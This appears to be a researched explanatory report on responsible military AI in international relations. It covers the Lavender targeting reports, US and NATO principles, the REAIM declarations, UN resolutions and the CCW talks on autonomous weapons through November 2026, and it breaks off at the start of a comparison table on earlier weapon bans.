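# Responsible use of military AI in international relations research

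## Responsible military AI and the researchers who study it

Responsible military AI is the idea that armed forces may use artificial intelligence (AI) if they meet stated conditions, such as lawfulness, testing, human oversight and accountability. The US defence department adopted an early list of such conditions in 2020, and dozens of governments have since endorsed declarations with similar conditions. International relations scholars, who study how states deal with one another, ask why states accept or refuse such limits and whether the limits keep people in control of the use of force.

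### Weapons, advice and the person in the loop

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system, Lavender, to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reprints part of his account. Early in the war, he wrote, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to check why the software had picked a person or to examine the raw intelligence. One source told him of spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure the target was male. The Israeli military replied, in a statement quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. This reply describes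 the army's rules and does not directly address the practice the source described, though the 20-second figure rests on unnamed testimony.

Lavender is a decision support system, which is software that gives people analysis, predictions or recommended targets but does not itself apply force. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* makes the same point about the war in Gaza, where intelligence units used software to rank people and infrastructure by their likely links to militant groups, and people then approved the strikes.

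An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition is close to one in a 2023 US defence department directive, which Schraagen quotes in *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*. He also cites a review by Taddeo and Blanchard that found 12 definitions from states and leading international bodies. Schraagen distinguishes autonomy from AI. The Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, short-range guns that defend ships, operate fully automatically on conventional programming and need no AI. Lavender, by contrast, uses AI but is not an autonomous weapon.

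A government can prohibit a weapon by naming it in a treaty, but advice is harder to specify. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that a judgment that is part of a process is much harder to regulate than a physical weapon.

A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each attack, and "on the loop" when a person supervises and can intervene. The officer with the Lavender list was in the loop, while a sailor who watches over an automatic gun and can switch it off is on the loop. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, US targeting doctrine as revised in April 2026 describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them.

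Under either label, the person may lack the time, information or authority to refuse. Researchers therefore speak of human control, meaning people's ability to understand, direct and stop a use of force, and to answer for it. Governments disagree about what human control requires. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is one threat to it. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not amount to control.

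### How "responsible AI" entered military policy

The phrase has a traceable history. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, spent 15 months drafting principles for military AI, and the department adopted five of them in February 2020. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* sets them out:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
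- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology, and can audit its methods and data sources.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses over its whole life.
- Governable: people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

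At this stage "responsible" was one of five adjectives and had a fairly narrow meaning, but it soon became the name of the whole programme. By February 2021 the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was reviewing the first year of the principles under the title *JAIC's AI Ethical Principles – Highlighting the Progress and Future of Responsible AI in the DoD*. That May the deputy secretary of defence issued a memorandum on "Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence".

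NATO followed in October 2021 with its first AI strategy, which presented six Principles of Responsible Use as a baseline for members across all types of AI application. Five correspond closely to American principles, although NATO's responsibility principle also includes accountability. The other, lawfulness, comes first in NATO's list, and the US list does not name it separately. NATO reaffirmed all six when it later revised the strategy.

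In *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, Liivoja (2025) compared seven sets of principles and related texts, including those of Britain and Singapore, and concluded that whether principles are called "guiding", "ethical" or "responsible" is arguably inconsequential. He found no coherent ethical theory behind the "ethical" label, and some of the principles seemed to him prudent rather than moral. All of them offer guidance without legal force. Because some lists name lawfulness as a separate item, he infers that their drafters consider obeying the law necessary but not sufficient for responsible use.

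The word "responsible" entered wider diplomacy in February 2023, when the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. The Government of the Netherlands' *Call for Proposals* (2022) defined the subject as the use of force and the steps and decisions leading to it. This covered weapons, intelligence and surveillance, data analysis, and command and control. The hosts left autonomous weapons to "the appropriate fora". The main one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, the UN treaty under which states negotiate about such weapons by consensus.

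Responsible military AI is therefore a much wider subject than autonomous weapons. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists command and control, intelligence, advanced autonomy, logistics, training and organisational support among the uses. What counts as "military" also varies by country, since some give their armed forces policing, border control or disaster relief, and others confine them to the battlefield. International relations scholars add AI that advises political leaders on the resort to force, meaning whether to start or enter a war rather than how to fight it.

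### Norms, soft law and the law of war

Three kinds of rule run through the research.

A norm is a shared understanding, written or not, of what behaviour is appropriate for a given kind of actor. Governments accused of using poison gas usually deny it, which suggests that they know what others expect of a state. A norm need not be good. Interviewed by Ruigrok (2026) in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, gives the example of slavery, which people once treated as normal and now regard as utterly inappropriate.

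Soft law consists of written commitments that are not legally binding, such as declarations and lists of principles. NATO's six principles are an example. A member that ignored the principle on bias would face awkward questions from its allies, but it would not have broken a treaty.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, is binding. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, other people taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires commanders to take feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians. An officer who learns before a strike that the target is a family home with no military use must call off the strike, whatever the software recommended.

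A norm in the scholars' sense can conflict with the law. If many armed forces came to regard 20 seconds as a normal time for approving a target, that would be such a norm, even if lawyers argued that it breached the duty of precaution.

### Four approaches to restraint

In *Charting AI IR*, Baele and Bukhari sort the literature on AI and world politics by subject: warfare, international law and norms, and strategy. Sorting scholars by the kind of explanation they look for is more useful for studying restraint.

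Rationalist scholars treat states as actors that weigh gains against losses, and they ask when restraint serves a state's interests. Suppose two rivals would both prefer that officers on each side approve every strike, but each fears that the other will drop the approval step and act faster. If neither can see inside the other's command posts, each has a reason to drop it too, and both end up with an outcome neither wanted. Whether they can avoid this depends on how much a state would gain by cheating, how soon the other would notice, and how it could respond.

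James Fearon's work on bargaining and war supplies much of the vocabulary, especially for the problems of hidden information and of promises that a state will later have reason to break. Michael Horowitz has applied this style of reasoning to military AI, asking for instance whether the spread of AI through the civilian economy reduces the reward for adopting it first. Such scholars are also interested in confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as sharing information or giving notice of tests, that lower the risk of misreading a rival. The Straits Times quotes the revised US doctrine as warning that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems, which is reasoning these scholars would recognise.

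Constructivists doubt that account because a government's idea of its own interest can change. They study how states come to see conduct as appropriate. In 1998, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a "life cycle" of norms. Campaigners first persuade some governments that a practice is wrong. Once enough have agreed, others join because they want to be respectable states. Finally, officials take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Baele and Bukhari apply the model to the campaign against autonomous weapons, and they also describe "antipreneurs", who work to dilute a norm as it forms.

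Rationalists and constructivists disagree about what counts as evidence. To a constructivist, a government that gives elaborate reasons for keeping humans in the loop shows that the expectation to do so has some influence on it. A rationalist can answer that reasons are easy to give, and that the test is whether the government keeps humans in the loop when doing so puts it at a disadvantage in battle.

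Practice theory is the study of what daily routines make normal, and Bode and Hendrik Huelss are its best-known proponents on this subject. Bode told Ruigrok that diplomats often begin to debate a military technology only after armed forces have used it for years, as happened with landmines, and that ideas of acceptable use form in the meantime without anyone announcing them. A practice theorist would therefore take a close interest in the army targeter described in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up on his screen.

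Most of the relevant routines are secret, so Bode's team attends UN meetings, talks to officials off the record, reads manufacturers' brochures and compares military systems with more fully documented civilian ones. Her work covers China, Japan, Russia and the United States, but the team could not observe exercises directly, especially in Russia and China. She has also sat on a commission on responsible military AI that the Dutch government financed. This role brings her closer to the officials she studies and perhaps gives her a stake in what they decide.

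Critical scholars, prominent among them the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the anthropologist of technology Lucy Suchman, ask whom the word "responsible" serves. They suspect that a list of conditions may do more to license a technology than to restrain it, because it shifts the debate from whether to use the technology to how. The REAIM (2023) Call to Action offers some support for this suspicion, since it treats adopting AI too slowly as a danger alongside adopting it too early. Governments can also change what the word means. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful" systems that the department uses securely and within the law, and that he dismissed "equitable AI". Equitable had been the second of the five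 principles of 2020.

Critics of AI ethics in general make a related charge of "ethics washing", meaning that the principles serve the organisations paying for them. Schraagen accepts some of the criticism but replies that principles are a starting point, and that publishing them is valuable because anyone can then examine them. Another question is who gets to write the conditions. Baele and Bukhari quote the diplomat Eugenio Garcia's complaint that many areas of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean are completely absent from the debate.

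Few scholars use only one of these approaches. Bode writes as much about norms as about practices, and scholars who study campaigns often use rationalist arguments to explain why the strongest military powers resist campaigners' demands.

### What lawyers and engineers ask instead

Lawyers and engineers study many of the same systems. In a good example of the legal work, Liivoja asks whether each principle restates existing law, helps to interpret it, or goes beyond it. The British principle of "human-centricity", for instance, requires an assessment of a system's good and bad effects on people. The law already requires an assessment where a system might injure or kill civilians, but Liivoja concludes that the British principle goes well beyond that.

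Engineers want to know how to build a system that meets the conditions for responsible use. The volume that Schraagen introduces describes a method for checking a system against stated values throughout its life. It also describes an air-defence demonstrator that lets soldiers experience AI in the targeting cycle, including the stress, as realistically as possible.

International relations scholars rarely test AI systems, and some worry about the consequences. In the same forum as Baele and Bukhari, Christopher Whyte, Scott Cuomo and Benjamin Jensen complain that colleagues tend to tell "bigger, faster, smarter, better" stories about AI, much as early writing on cyber conflict went beyond the evidence. They propose studying institutions and social habits, which they expect to shape the effects of AI on world politics more than the technology does.

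Researchers in different fields would ask different questions about the officer with 20 seconds. A lawyer would ask whether he took the feasible precautions, and an engineer would ask whether his screen showed anything that could have made him doubt the recommendation. A scholar of international relations would ask how an army came to regard 20 seconds as enough, whether other armies are coming to the same view, and what might lead their governments to agree on a stricter standard.

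## What governments have agreed about military AI

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. Existing law, above all international humanitarian law, still binds armed forces that use it, and governments restate this in almost every document they sign on the subject. Their further commitments are political and not legally binding. Many governments have endorsed declarations at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, and more than 50 have endorsed a separate declaration that the United States drafted in 2023. The UN General Assembly passes resolutions on military AI, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. None of the resulting texts sets a minimum time for approving a target.

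### The REAIM summits

The Call to Action, which governments endorsed in The Hague in February 2023, is short and general. Its endorsers agreed that armed forces should use AI in accordance with international law and that people remain responsible for the decisions they take with its help. They also invited each other to develop national strategies and principles. A government could do most of this by publishing a policy document.

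In Seoul in September 2024, endorsers of the Blueprint for Action agreed to maintain appropriate human involvement in military AI, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. They also agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Pathways to Action, the outcome of the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, is the most practical of the series. REAIM addressed it to companies, universities and civil society as well as states. It recommends that governments carry out legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, test each system for a defined use, keep audit trails, train operators before a system enters service, and name a national official for the subject. The risks it lists include advances in AI that outpace the methods for checking it, including artificial general intelligence or even artificial superintelligence.

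The Pathways also list voluntary confidence-building measures. States could exchange national policies and legal review methods, hold joint table-top exercises, visit each other's centres of excellence and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

The text is very loosely worded. The signatories "invite" everyone concerned to act "as applicable", and many paragraphs begin with verbs such as "consider", "encourage" or "promote". A government could endorse the text and then assess no risks without breaking a promise, because the relevant paragraph is only an invitation to consider risk assessments.

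Fewer states have endorsed the Pathways than endorsed the Blueprint or the Call to Action. Of the 85 states that attended the 2026 summit, 35 had signed the Pathways by the time it closed. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, put the number at 40 three weeks later. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), an undated list, has 45 names. More than 60 states had endorsed the Blueprint. Figures for the Call to Action conflict. The RSIS commentary gives "more than 50", but press reports on the day gave more than 60, possibly because reporters counted delegations in the hall. Support therefore either rose or held steady from the Call to Action to the Blueprint, then fell with the Pathways.

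The United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action. The United States also endorsed the Blueprint, but China did not. Neither has endorsed the Pathways, nor have Russia, India or Israel. The list of Pathways endorsers is heavily European, with 22 of the European Union's 27 members (all but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia). Only four African and three Latin American states are on it, so Garcia's complaint about who takes part in this debate is still partly valid.

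RSIS points to several circumstances behind the drop. The organisers had planned the summit for the second half of 2025, and governments' interest seems to have faded during the delay. Relations between Washington and Beijing had worsened, and the United States and Europe were quarrelling over Greenland, Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. These explanations are plausible, but a commentary written within weeks of the summit cannot show which of them kept a given government from signing.

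### What states took from the Global Commission

The delegations in A Coruña had expert advice from the Global Commission on REAIM, the Dutch-financed body on which Bode sat. The Commission had published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. In the Pathways, the signatories "take note" of the report, which in diplomatic language means they received it without adopting it.

RSIS compared the two texts. The signatories broadly accepted the commission's three guiding principles: that international law applies, that developers should follow a structured process of design and testing across a system's whole life, and that the people involved should be able to exercise informed human agency. The commission's five core recommendations fared worse. States took up two of them, on anchoring military AI in ethics and international law and on national policies that guarantee human responsibility.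 They left out three:

- a legally binding agreement to retain human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons
- a permanent mechanism for dialogue
- a central network of experts to help states build knowledge and capacity.

RSIS finds none of these omissions surprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals and new institutions cost money. The first explanation needs qualifying. The United States and others had accepted non-binding language on nuclear weapons in the Blueprint only 17 months earlier, and in 2026 even that was dropped. The third omission is less complete than RSIS suggests, because the signatories did endorse regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contact points. Together these amount to a decentralised version of the expert network, with no central body to fund.

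### The American declaration of 2023

During the Hague summit, the US State Department announced its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. After consulting other governments, it issued a revised version with ten measures in November 2023. Many of them, including the one on unintended bias, follow the Pentagon's 2020 principles. Endorsing states should also conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, and train users to resist automation bias. The State Department dropped the February version's provision on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

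Unlike the REAIM texts, the declaration is addressed only to states. Endorsing governments met in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups to compare how they were implementing its measures. China and Russia did not endorse the declaration.

The declaration's standing appears weak. A text like this loses influence once its sponsor stops convening meetings and recruiting endorsers, even if no state formally withdraws. The US administration that took office in January 2025 has declined to endorse the Pathways, and Hegseth's dismissal of "equitable AI" in January 2026 is hard to reconcile with the declaration's measure on unintended bias. Neither act cancels the declaration, and other endorsers can still apply its ten measures at home, but the government that wrote them is no longer an obvious advocate for them.

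### Resolutions of the General Assembly

UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI are recommendations, but every member state has a vote. In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the Assembly addressed military AI as a whole for the first time. It affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, which he did in a report the following year. Resolution 80/58 of 2025 called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026. Delegations at such exchanges compare positions but do not negotiate a text. RSIS hoped at most that they would recover some of the momentum lost since the Seoul summit.

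The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The resolution deals only with autonomous weapons. In the preamble, the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's call for a binding instrument that would prohibit some of these weapons outright and have states regulate the rest.

Such resolutions pass first through the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state. Its votes on autonomous weapons have been lopsided for years. In November 2024, 161 states voted in favour, 3 voted against and 13 abstained (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). A year later, 156 voted in favour, 5 voted against and 8 abstained (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In October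 2026, a few weeks before the CCW conference, 163 voted in favour, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

These vote totals have barely moved in three years, but the content of the resolutions has changed more. The 2025 resolution urged the CCW to complete a set of elements with a view to future negotiations, whereas the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the 2026 text as a call to negotiate an instrument.

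### How the CCW reached its text of September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. At its Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, a majority wanted to open negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, in *Killer Robots* (2021), held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for preventing this. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, which found little support. States agreed to meet for ten days in 2022 to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures.

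In 2023 the parties gave their Group of Governmental Experts, where national delegations do the detailed work, a more definite task. The group was to formulate by consensus a set of elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding. It had three years, which was a first according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, organised the work around a "rolling text" that he revised as delegations commented.

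In a working paper that the CCW (2025) circulated in November 2025, some delegations called the draft "a sufficient basis to fulfil the mandate". But Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reported that participants in discussions in January 2026 regretted the loss of previously agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability. In March, Le Poidevin (2026) reported the chair's warning that progress was urgently needed.

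The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Campaigners were already accusing leading countries of stalling before the text was public, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In den Bosch summarised the report a week after its adoption, at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that was automatically transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report includes a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, a statement that humanitarian law applies to them, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility.

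The December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* (2025), from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, characterised such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day of talks, the chair read out delegations' understanding that the final version covers systems based on what they can do, whatever their designers intended. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a weapon out of the category by giving it a different official purpose.

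He also distinguished targets that people choose from targets that the machine chooses. If an officer identifies a particular column of vehicles and sends a weapon against it, the officer has determined the group of targets. If the officer instead sets the weapon to attack a type of vehicle, and the weapon identifies which objects in the area belong to that type, the weapon falls within the characterisation.

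Delegations accepted the report but disagreed about what it meant. Turkey stated for the record that "control and human judgment" created no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. It read every "must" in the text as a restatement of duties a state already had. It also said the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

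Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted the elements to be the starting point for a treaty. Consensus in September meant that no delegation objected strongly enough to stop the report, and the argument over its purpose continued in November.

### The Seventh Review Conference

Before the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch treaty negotiations. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, a treaty attached to the CCW. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

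Procedural disputes took up much of the week. On the opening day, Russia objected to the participation of observers, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, which appeared before the talks had finished. Delegations then had to meet informally, and the conference never carried out its regular review of how states apply the convention. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of states that are not parties to the convention.

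Reports agree on which countries led the opposition to binding rules but differ on how many others shared it. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), a Reuters story, says around 100 countries favour binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 in favour. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, adds South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany to the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also says European and NATO states were open to a new protocol, so the position of the European countries on its list is uncertain. Head Topics reported that France sought a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions.

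Diplomats told The Guardian that, of the two largest opponents, Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the United States had looked for wording everyone could accept. Head Topics reported that the United States had proposed stretching any negotiations over five years.

Before dawn on Saturday 21 November, the parties agreed to instruct the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by consensus during 2027 and 2028. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate". According to Anews, the instrument will address how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states implement it, alongside other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend a legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

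According to Anews, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open" and urged states to aim for the strongest text possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Campaigners quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) called the mandate watered down and accused governments of putting the problem off for another two years. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

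The diplomat's judgement seems about right, given the three mandates. In 2021 states agreed to elaborate "possible measures". In 2023 they agreed to formulate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 to elaborate the instrument itself. The verbs are similar, but each mandate names a more definite goal than the last. Still, states have taken five years to move from discussing measures to drafting an instrument that may be voluntary.

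### How the texts describe human control

The texts differ in what they cover and in how much they ask of the person involved.

| Text | What it contains on the human role |
|---|---|
| Call to Action (2023) | Safeguards and human oversight, bearing in mind people's limited time and capacity |
| US Political Declaration (November 2023) | Senior oversight of high-consequence uses; trained users who can make informed judgements; the ability to deactivate a system |
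| Blueprint for Action (2024) | Appropriate human involvement, including human judgement and control over the use of force |
| Pathways to Action (2026) | Decision support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement"; the degree of involvement depends on context |
| CCW expert group's elements (September 2026) | "Control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict |

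The Pathways refer to human judgement and involvement but do not use the phrase "human control". The signatories agreed that the right amount depends on the operational context, the system's function and capabilities, the operator's training and fatigue, and the balance of risks and benefits. This language is weaker than the Blueprint's on the use of force, but the Pathways are more explicit about software like Lavender because they address decision support systems by name.

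Under this wording, a government could still defend spending 20 seconds on each target by arguing that the context called for speed. A critic could answer that checking a target's sex is not exercising judgement and that the software had replaced the officer, but no one is responsible for settling the disagreement.

The CCW wording also changed during 2026. In January delegations were still debating "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and one wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow for it. By September the phrase was "control and human judgment", in which "human" modifies only "judgment". This may be a minor drafting change, but delegations spent hours of one night on a handful of words, so it may equally be a concession to states that dislike the idea of human control over a weapon.

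### Why the promises remain voluntary

The consensus rule is the most obvious explanation. In 1980, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal formulated a "law of the least ambitious programme", which holds that when every party must consent, a group can go only as far as its least enthusiastic member allows. The November conference fits this closely. A majority wanted negotiations, a few powerful states did not, and the outcome is roughly what those few could tolerate. The General Assembly votes by majority, so 163 states could back a call there that the CCW could not adopt the following month. The most recent CCW protocol dates from 2003, and governments that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions negotiated those treaties outside the CCW.

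Defenders of consensus reply that it keeps the countries with the relevant armies in the talks. Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject, and in den Bosch argued that the September report showed rivals could still find common ground. A treaty without Russia, the United States or Israel would mostly bind states that are less likely to field such weapons. Human Rights Watch had called for an independent process in 2021. The dispute over whether such a treaty would influence states that don't join is part of the campaign for a ban.

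A need for consensus cannot explain the mild language of the REAIM declarations, however, because any group of willing states could sign a more demanding one without asking the rest. States presumably chose mild language to attract the large military powers, but they lost those powers' support in 2026 anyway. Endorsements fell between Seoul and A Coruña as the wording on control over force grew softer, so strict language on that point is unlikely to have driven governments away. The longer list of national measures may have deterred some.

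Scholars of international institutions would also look at the number of forums. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in 2004 for a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. States can then take an issue to whichever institution has rules that favour them. Russia told the September meeting that the CCW was the best possible platform and that discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive, but in November it obstructed that same platform. The two positions are consistent if Russia wants to keep the subject where it has a veto. Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, as an alternative.

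Some observers blame this overlap for the thin support in A Coruña, arguing that governments had shifted their attention to New York. RSIS disagrees, because the Netherlands and South Korea led REAIM and also sponsored both General Assembly resolutions on military AI. They were carrying ideas from the summits to a wider audience. This is a good reason to doubt that the sponsors saw the forums as competitors, but it doesn't show how other governments used them. A foreign ministry with few specialists might well have decided that one set of meetings was enough.

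The CCW talks concern weapons, so they do not cover software that only recommends targets. REAIM and resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 do cover such software, but the commitments on it are the weakest.

RSIS credits REAIM's survival mainly to middle powers, states with diplomatic weight but without the military strength of the United States or China. The Netherlands started the summits, South Korea and Spain hosted the next two, and all three can continue without superpower approval. Middle powers are good at convening meetings and drafting texts, but they cannot supply the superpower signatures that would make those texts matter most. The third summit, in A Coruña, ended without a host or a date for a fourth. RSIS suggests that any future summit should drop outcome documents and work on practical guardrails.

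Researchers disagree most about the effect of these voluntary commitments. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued that soft law is easier to agree on, lets states learn while they remain uncertain, and sometimes leads to binding rules. Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack replied in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) that when powerful states disagree, they may use soft law to undermine or forestall hard law. Human Rights Watch took the second view in 2021, when it warned that voluntary measures would pave the way for widespread use of autonomous weapons.

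The CCW record offers some support for Abbott and Snidal, because the elements of September 2026 began as a draft that did not prejudge the outcome, and states are now to build an instrument from that work. Turkey's statement supports the other side, since the country joined the consensus on the express condition that the text should not lead to a treaty.

A government's endorsement of soft law is weak evidence of whether it wants a treaty. The Guardian listed six opponents of binding law in addition to the three that Reuters named, and all six have endorsed the Pathways. So have four of the seven states that proposed treaty negotiations (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama), while Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand have not. Some signatories evidently regard the declarations as a beginning, and others regard them as sufficient. They will first have to choose between these positions when the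 expert group makes its recommendation on legal form in 2028.

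## Banning autonomous weapons or setting conditions for their use

Campaigners for a treaty want governments to ban machines that decide whom to kill. The governments behind the REAIM declarations assume that armed forces will use AI, and try to agree on how they should. The CCW's experts will have to combine these approaches or choose between them when they draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Scholars disagree about how a weapon comes to be seen as unacceptable, and about whether talk of "responsible use" helps or hinders that process.

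### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink argued that different people and motives drive each of the three stages of a norm's life cycle. In the first stage, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade others to accept the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then pressed armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutral. Entrepreneurs name a problem and describe it so that a familiar practice looks wrong, which scholars call framing. They also need an organisation that gives them access to ministers and journalists.

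The second stage begins at a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink observed that this rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm, and that some states matter more than others. A "critical" state is one whose refusal would undermine the norm's purpose. By May 1997 about 60 states supported a ban on landmines, and in the middle of that year Britain and France, which both produced mines, decided to support it. More than 120 states signed the treaty in December. After the tipping point, governments join even without much pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, fit in or think well of themselves. Twenty states gave women the vote in the eighty years to 1930, and nearly fifty more did in the next twenty.

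The norm that protects medics has reached the last stage. Armies teach it to recruits, and hardly anyone reopens the question.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots fits the first stage well. A few academics warned about autonomous weapons in the 2000s and formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012, and a coalition launched the campaign in London in April 2013. By 2020 the coalition had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. Another campaigning group, Article 36, gave diplomats the phrase "meaningful human control".

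It is hard to say whether the norm has tipped. In 2020, 30 states supported a ban. Around 100 now favour binding rules, which is a weaker position than supporting a ban but is held by well over a third of the UN's 193 members. The United States, Russia and Israel, all plausible candidates for critical states, still refuse. Finnemore and Sikkink admitted that they had no theory of why norms tip when they do, so their model cannot be used to determine whether a cascade is on its way or whether the absence of these states will prevent one.

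Governments have not internalised the norm, but almost all affirm that people remain responsible for the use of force. Finnemore and Sikkink would count this as evidence that a norm exists, just as they counted the United States' elaborate explanations of why it still needed landmines in Korea. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) describes a less encouraging possibility, "norm signalling", in which a government professes a norm for the sake of its reputation but changes nothing.

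### Why this cause found backers

Few of the weapons that cause concern become the subject of a global campaign. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter treats killer robots as part of a wider question about which issues attract international attention. Her research stresses the role of "gatekeepers", established organisations whose support leads others to take a cause seriously. In disarmament, these are Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Negotiations followed when they took up small arms, but no comparable process began on depleted uranium ammunition, which they neglected.

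The history of the robots campaign fits her account, since the academics' committee had little effect on diplomats until Human Rights Watch joined. But this is only a correlation, and gatekeepers may pick causes they expect to win. Individual careers may also matter, because staff move between disarmament organisations and tend to favour issues that suit their expertise. Veterans of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions helped to plan the one against autonomous weapons, which may explain why they reused so many of the same methods.

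### What earlier bans had in their favour

In 2021, the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that this borrowing was a mistake. They are sympathetic critics, and Sauer belongs to the academics' committee that helped start the campaign. They systematically compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers and landmines, and referred to cluster munitions on some points.

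| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
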